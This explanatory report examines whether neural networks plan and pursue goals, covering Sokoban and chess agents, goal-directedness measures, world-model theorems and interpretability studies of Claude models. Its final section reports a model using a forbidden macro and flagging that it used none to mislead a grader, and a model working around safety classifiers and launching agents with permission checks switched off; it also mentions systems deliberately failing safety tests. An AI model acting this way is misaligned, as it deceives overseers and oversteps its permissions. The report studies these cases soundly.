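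Showing that a network uses an internal state still does not establish what that state represents. Baker and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain detects prey and triggers the strike, but still disagree about exactly what it represents. Similarly, researchers may know that an attention head in Leela carries information from one square to another without knowing whether that information is about a move, a threat or part of a pattern.

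### Must a planner search?

People who agree that a network must use its world model to plan may still disagree about what kind of use amounts to planning. In the strict conception described by Dolan and Dayan, the agent builds a tree with the present state at its root and possible future states on its branches, then searches it for the best course of action, either forwards from the root or backwards from the ends.

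The best reason to require a search is that weaker standards count too many systems as planners. The successor representation predicts consequences and acts on them, but it still follows a route that has become blocked. A search works from single steps, so a change to any step affects every route that includes it. This lets a system cope with situations it has not met before, as people usually expect a planner to do.

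On the other side, search is only one way to get this ability. Value iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning, repeatedly applies the rule

V(s) ← maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ ∑ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

to every state. R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. Values spread backwards from the reward, one step per round. In the example with the wall, the left passage would fall to 0 and the agent would go right. At no point does the method write out a complete route or compare one complete route with another. Each maximum compares only the next actions from one state. It would be odd to say that such an agent does not plan because it never built a tree, particularly as the Sokoban agent's path channels work in a broadly similar way.

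This report's definition of planning falls between these positions. It requires the agent to represent a sequence of possible actions and evaluate where they lead, but it doesn't require a particular procedure. Value iteration qualifies once the agent marks the best action in each state, because those marks form a route. An agent that forms one plan, finds it blocked and forms another also qualifies, even though it hardly searches. The successor representation doesn't qualify, because it contains no sequence of actions. Evidence that a network compares alternatives therefore strengthens the claim that it plans, but only the claim that it searches requires such evidence.

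### Rules and plans as a matter of degree

All this assumes that planners differ in kind from collections of rules. A sceptic can reply that the difference is only one of degree. Suppose an agent looks n steps ahead and then relies on stored values. With n = 0 it acts from habit, and with a very large n it is a full planner. Chess engines are in between, since they search some way ahead and then use a learned estimate of the position. No value of n marks the point where planning begins. A network could move along the same scale by gaining more rules, each covering a slightly longer pattern.

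Dolan and Dayan also think that habit and planning are probably the ends of a spectrum, and language models seem to fit this view. Hanna and Ameisen found no general planning mechanism in the Qwen models. The models learn to plan task by task, starting with common tasks, and larger models can plan on more of them. The largest model could choose "an" because "accountant" would follow, but it gave little sign of planning a line of verse around its rhyme. Whether that model plans can therefore only be answered well for a specific task.

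The distinction is meaningful even though the sceptic is right that it has no sharp boundary, because two agents can differ completely on a particular test. In the example with the wall, an agent that looks one step ahead from the junction uses the old value of L1, which is 8.1, and goes left. An agent that looks two steps ahead reaches L2, whose value has already fallen to 0, and goes right. If there were one more square between L1 and L2, an agent would have to look three steps ahead to reach L2. Russek and colleagues stress that such differences are categorical and do not come from one agent learning faster than another.

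Researchers can therefore measure degrees of planning. They can change a consequence one step from the choice, then two, then five, and record the greatest distance at which a change still alters the choice correctly. They can also vary how many changes the network has to combine. A planner limited by time or memory should get gradually worse as the distance grows, and extra thinking steps should help it. A network that relies on rules should do well on the patterns its rules cover and badly on others of the same length. If a network handled new combinations equally well at every distance the researchers could test, they would no longer make different predictions by describing it as a large set of heuristics than by describing it as a planner.

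## What planning evidence says about goal-directed reasoning

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a maze example to show how a network can learn a goal nobody intended. An agent is trained in mazes where every door is red, and it earns a reward for reaching a door. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, since either goal would produce the same behaviour in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that plans towards red things would reach them competently, by routes it had never taken. An agent that relied only on learned habits would be more likely to get lost. Evidence of planning therefore helps predict what a system will do outside training and how much harm a wrong goal could cause.

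### What a learned optimiser needs

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that does this, and its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

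The Sokoban agent does much of what search involves. It extends routes from boxes and targets at the same time, which Bush and colleagues compare to bidirectional search, a method that works from both ends until the two halves meet. But the agent may not rank finished routes by a score, since nobody has found separate values for rival plans. The objective is harder to locate. Paths grow from target squares, so the network treats those squares as places to bring boxes, but this preference may exist only in its kernel weights. If the network represented its objective explicitly, researchers should be able to edit it, for example to make the agent gather the boxes in a corner while the rest of the mechanism worked as before. This evidence does not quite support Taufeeque and colleagues' description of the agent as a mesa-optimiser.

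The complete Leela engine is an optimiser because of its built-in search. The policy network alone looks ahead, but there is no clear evidence that it compares different lines. It also predicts the result of the game, which is close to an explicit objective. Nobody has shown that it uses this prediction to score candidate moves, and it sometimes abandons a winning move that its look-ahead supports.

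A network that does not meet the definition could still be unsafe. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a system that pushes steadily towards a coherent but harmful outcome. They assume that search is enough to produce such behaviour, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that ignores the inside of a system altogether. On his view we may attribute goals and beliefs to anything whose behaviour they help us predict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right and goes one way or the other. They construct a range of imaginary mice that seek the cheese with varying success and are otherwise as random as possible. The score compares the best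 of these models with random guessing:

G = max E[ln q(d) − ln(1/k)]

Here d is the direction the real mouse takes, q(d) is the probability the model gave it, k is the number of options, and E is the average over the real mouse's choices. The maximum is over the imaginary mice. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that goes there 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

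A mouse with a simple reflex to turn towards cheese also scores 0.69, so planning is not necessary for goal-directedness in this sense. It isn't sufficient either. A mouse that planned carefully, but on a mental map with left and right swapped at random half the time, would reach the cheese on half its attempts and score 0.

The score also depends on which goals the researchers think of. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. An agent pursuing a goal nobody measured may get a low score, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not mean it is absent. When they enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, the score of an agent that played perfectly fell because the goal had become easier to reach by accident. They think methods that look inside a network could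 in principle do better, though they considered behavioural methods more practical at the time.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, want to separate how hard a system tries from how able it is. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the system's average performance, R₀ is that of random choices, and R* is what the system would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. For instance, if random towers of two blocks average 15 centimetres, a model's abilities would allow 17, and its actual towers average 16.5, it scores 0.75.

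To estimate R*, the researchers tested each ability separately. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of up to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure the blocks any number of times, with a typical error of 10 per cent. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took too few measurements, although they measured well when that was their only task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. But the measure again shows that goal-directedness can differ from planning ability, since a poor planner can score 1 by doing its best and an excellent planner scores less if it skips measuring the blocks.

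### What watching a system cannot settle

Even if a system has a goal and a world model, its behaviour may not reveal what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) start from assumptions that favour the observer, then change the environment. They assume that the system always takes the action its model rates best, that observers know what it is trying to maximise, and that it predicts the effects of its actions perfectly in the training environment.

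In their main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Two world models make the same predictions about everything observable in training, but different predictions about patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The table shows the percentage of good outcomes that each model predicts.

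| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40 | 60 |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20 | 80 |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80 | 40 |

A system with either model prefers B in training. When doctors start giving the second drug, a system with the first model still prefers B, while a system with the second model switches to A. No amount of observation in the original setting would show which model a system has.

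For changes like this, which fix a known variable at a known value, Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observers can rule out at least one action. If the system learns that something has changed but observers know nothing about how, they can never rule out any. Watching the system in several environments narrows the possibilities. But if the system has adopted a substitute for the objective that observers can see, and they know nothing about how the two are related, they can't infer anything about its choice in the new environment from its past behaviour.

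These results show that passive observation has limits, but they do not guarantee that examining a system's internals would work. They do suggest a use for editing those internals. If researchers could hold constant the blood pressure that the medical system encodes, its choice might reveal, before any patient took the second drug, which model it had.

Arghal and colleagues give two more practical reasons to combine behaviour with internal evidence. A system that fails may have the right goal but lack the ability to achieve it. A system with the wrong goal may behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, if that serves its goal. Judging a system's actions against its own beliefs is a sound response, but it requires finding beliefs that the system acts on. Arghal and colleagues did not find such beliefs when they edited GPT-OSS-20B.

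Arghal and colleagues' behavioural tests may reveal more about the model's goals. In some grids they placed a key with no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards it. When one of two equally short routes passed a useless key, the model collected it 67.3 per cent of the time. On a behavioural account, the model has a weak goal of collecting keys if assuming that goal helps us predict its behaviour better. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association left over from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. We cannot tell from the counts whether the model plans to fetch the key or just drifts towards it.

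### A world model recovered from choices

Observers can learn much more when they are able to set the goals themselves. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent in this way can work out how its environment behaves. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change.
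- The agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions to choose from.
- Given the same history and the same goal, the agent always does the same thing.
- For every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, where n is greater than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

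|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's "forward" command works with unknown probability P. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the command work at most 60 times in 100 attempts, or press a blue button and have it work more than 60 times. A competent robot presses blue if P is well above 0.6 and red if P is well below. The observer repeats the bet with other numbers in place of 60 and estimates P from the number at which the robot switches buttons.

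The estimate improves as the agent masters longer goals. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.0075 for n = 10,001. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the last assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

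The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such agents need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Later work relaxes other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, and shows that a narrower set of goals is enough. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) reaches a similar result for partly hidden environments that reset after each episode.

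Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to have such wide abilities must learn a world model. They also say they have not shown what the agent does with the model, including whether it plans with it. For example, a rulebook like the one that could imitate any planner would satisfy all the assumptions if it listed the best action for every goal and every history. By asking enough questions, an observer could work out from its answers that the "forward" command succeeds 60 per cent of the time. This world model is a property of the whole set of answers, and no single entry contains the number. The agent needs only one entry at a time, and looking it up involves no prediction.

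A real network is too small to store a separate rule for every situation, and a reusable model of the environment would be an efficient substitute. This makes it more plausible that a very general agent uses a world model when it acts. To confirm this, researchers would still need to edit the world model and see the agent's behaviour change.

Researchers measure how a network responds to such edits and don't assume that it will respond sensibly. This answers an objection from Richens and colleagues, who argue that expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a change in its world model assumes that it has one, which risks circular reasoning. Othello-GPT's moves could have stayed the same after its internal board was altered, just as GPT-OSS-20B's move did after most of the edits to its activations.

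### From a plan to a goal

Every planner has a goal in a minimal sense, because it needs some standard for preferring one outcome to another. That standard may last no longer than the task. When Claude plans a line of verse to end in "rabbit", the word is its target for that line, and nothing suggests that it pursues the same target in other conversations. Chat models also take most of their goals from the prompt. If one plans how to do what the user asked, we learn about its abilities but very little about what it would pursue unasked. We can't learn this from the theorem either, because the observer must already know the agent's goal.

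Evidence that an agent plans also doesn't show which goal it is planning toward. If every door in training is red, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would plan the same routes. Researchers have to test the agent where the possible goals lead to different routes, as they did by moving the cheese away from the corner of the maze, and then check that editing the goal it encodes changes its route to match.

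Evidence that a network plans in one domain does not establish that it can pursue goals in general. The Sokoban agent's kernels encode how boxes move on a grid, and there is no reason to expect them to help with anything else. In the Qwen models, planning developed task by task. Everitt and colleagues found that a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, but all four of their main tasks involved stacking or arranging blocks. The theorem shows that wide competence implies a world model, but the converse does not follow, so a network may model one small world well and plan in it without being able to pursue goals anywhere else.

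Failing to find a plan is weak evidence that there is none, and how weak depends on the method. Suppose a method detects half of all real plans and wrongly reports a plan in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. If we initially put the probability of planning at 50 per cent, a negative result should lower it only to 34 per cent. Researchers could measure the detection rate by trying the method on networks they already know to plan. Until they do, they can't tell how much a negative result reflects the method's limits rather than the absence of a plan.

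### What laboratories measured in 2026

Anthropic now uses internal evidence when it assesses models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for putting activations into words. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One receives the activations on a single token and writes a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

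The researchers first applied the method to the carrot couplet. The text produced from Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the related words to match, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some lines made little sense, so the edit did not always produce a complete new plan. An edit built from the word "mouse" might also just make that word more likely.

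A second experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt indicated that Opus 4.6 would earn a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and edited the activations on one token of the prompt to match, odd answers became much more common. The increase was larger than when they added a random vector. This is good evidence that a belief affects the choice, because the edit reversed what the model took to be rewarded without naming a number. It is not evidence of planning, because a reflex to follow whatever the prompt rewards would produce the same result.

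Other findings rest more on reading a model's activations than on editing them. In one training run, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions forbade, then set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The text decoded from its activations described this as a way to mislead a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no edit that tests whether this intention caused the action. The decoded text also contains false claims about the input at a substantial rate. Broad themes and claims that recur across several tokens are more reliable, but claims about the model's intentions can't be checked against visible text, as claims about the input can.

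The researchers had a better check on whether a model suspects it is being tested. They decoded 50 random tokens from each conversation into text and counted the model as suspicious if any of the 50 texts referred to a test. This flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Measured suspicion was higher in real tests and fell when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. The readings therefore seem to track something real, but they don't show how suspicion affects what the model does.

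The method also helped AI agents find the root cause of misalignment in a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Agents that could read the decoded texts did better than those that couldn't. This test is valuable because the researchers knew the right answer, which nobody does for a model in ordinary use.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes an analysis of internal representations that mediate destructive actions. A representation can mediate an action without being a goal. For example, the agent's representation of the door at the junction mediates its turn, but the door is not the agent's goal.

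In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, the later Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic concludes from monitoring the model's use inside the company that these actions served the user's task and not "any independent goal". This monitoring is reasonable evidence about the incidents themselves, but an independent goal that happened to favour finishing the task would have looked the same.

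In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi quotes a much harsher judgement from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who says that interpretability cannot yet decode a model's preferences "at even the thermostat level". A thermostat's goal is a single number that anyone can read and change. His claim is too strong for neural networks in general, because researchers have found where a maze agent encodes the cheese's location and sent the agent elsewhere by changing a single activation. The claim is much harder to dispute for Claude, because the edits to Opus 4.6 changed the end of a couplet and a belief about which numbers earn a reward, neither of which is a lasting preference.
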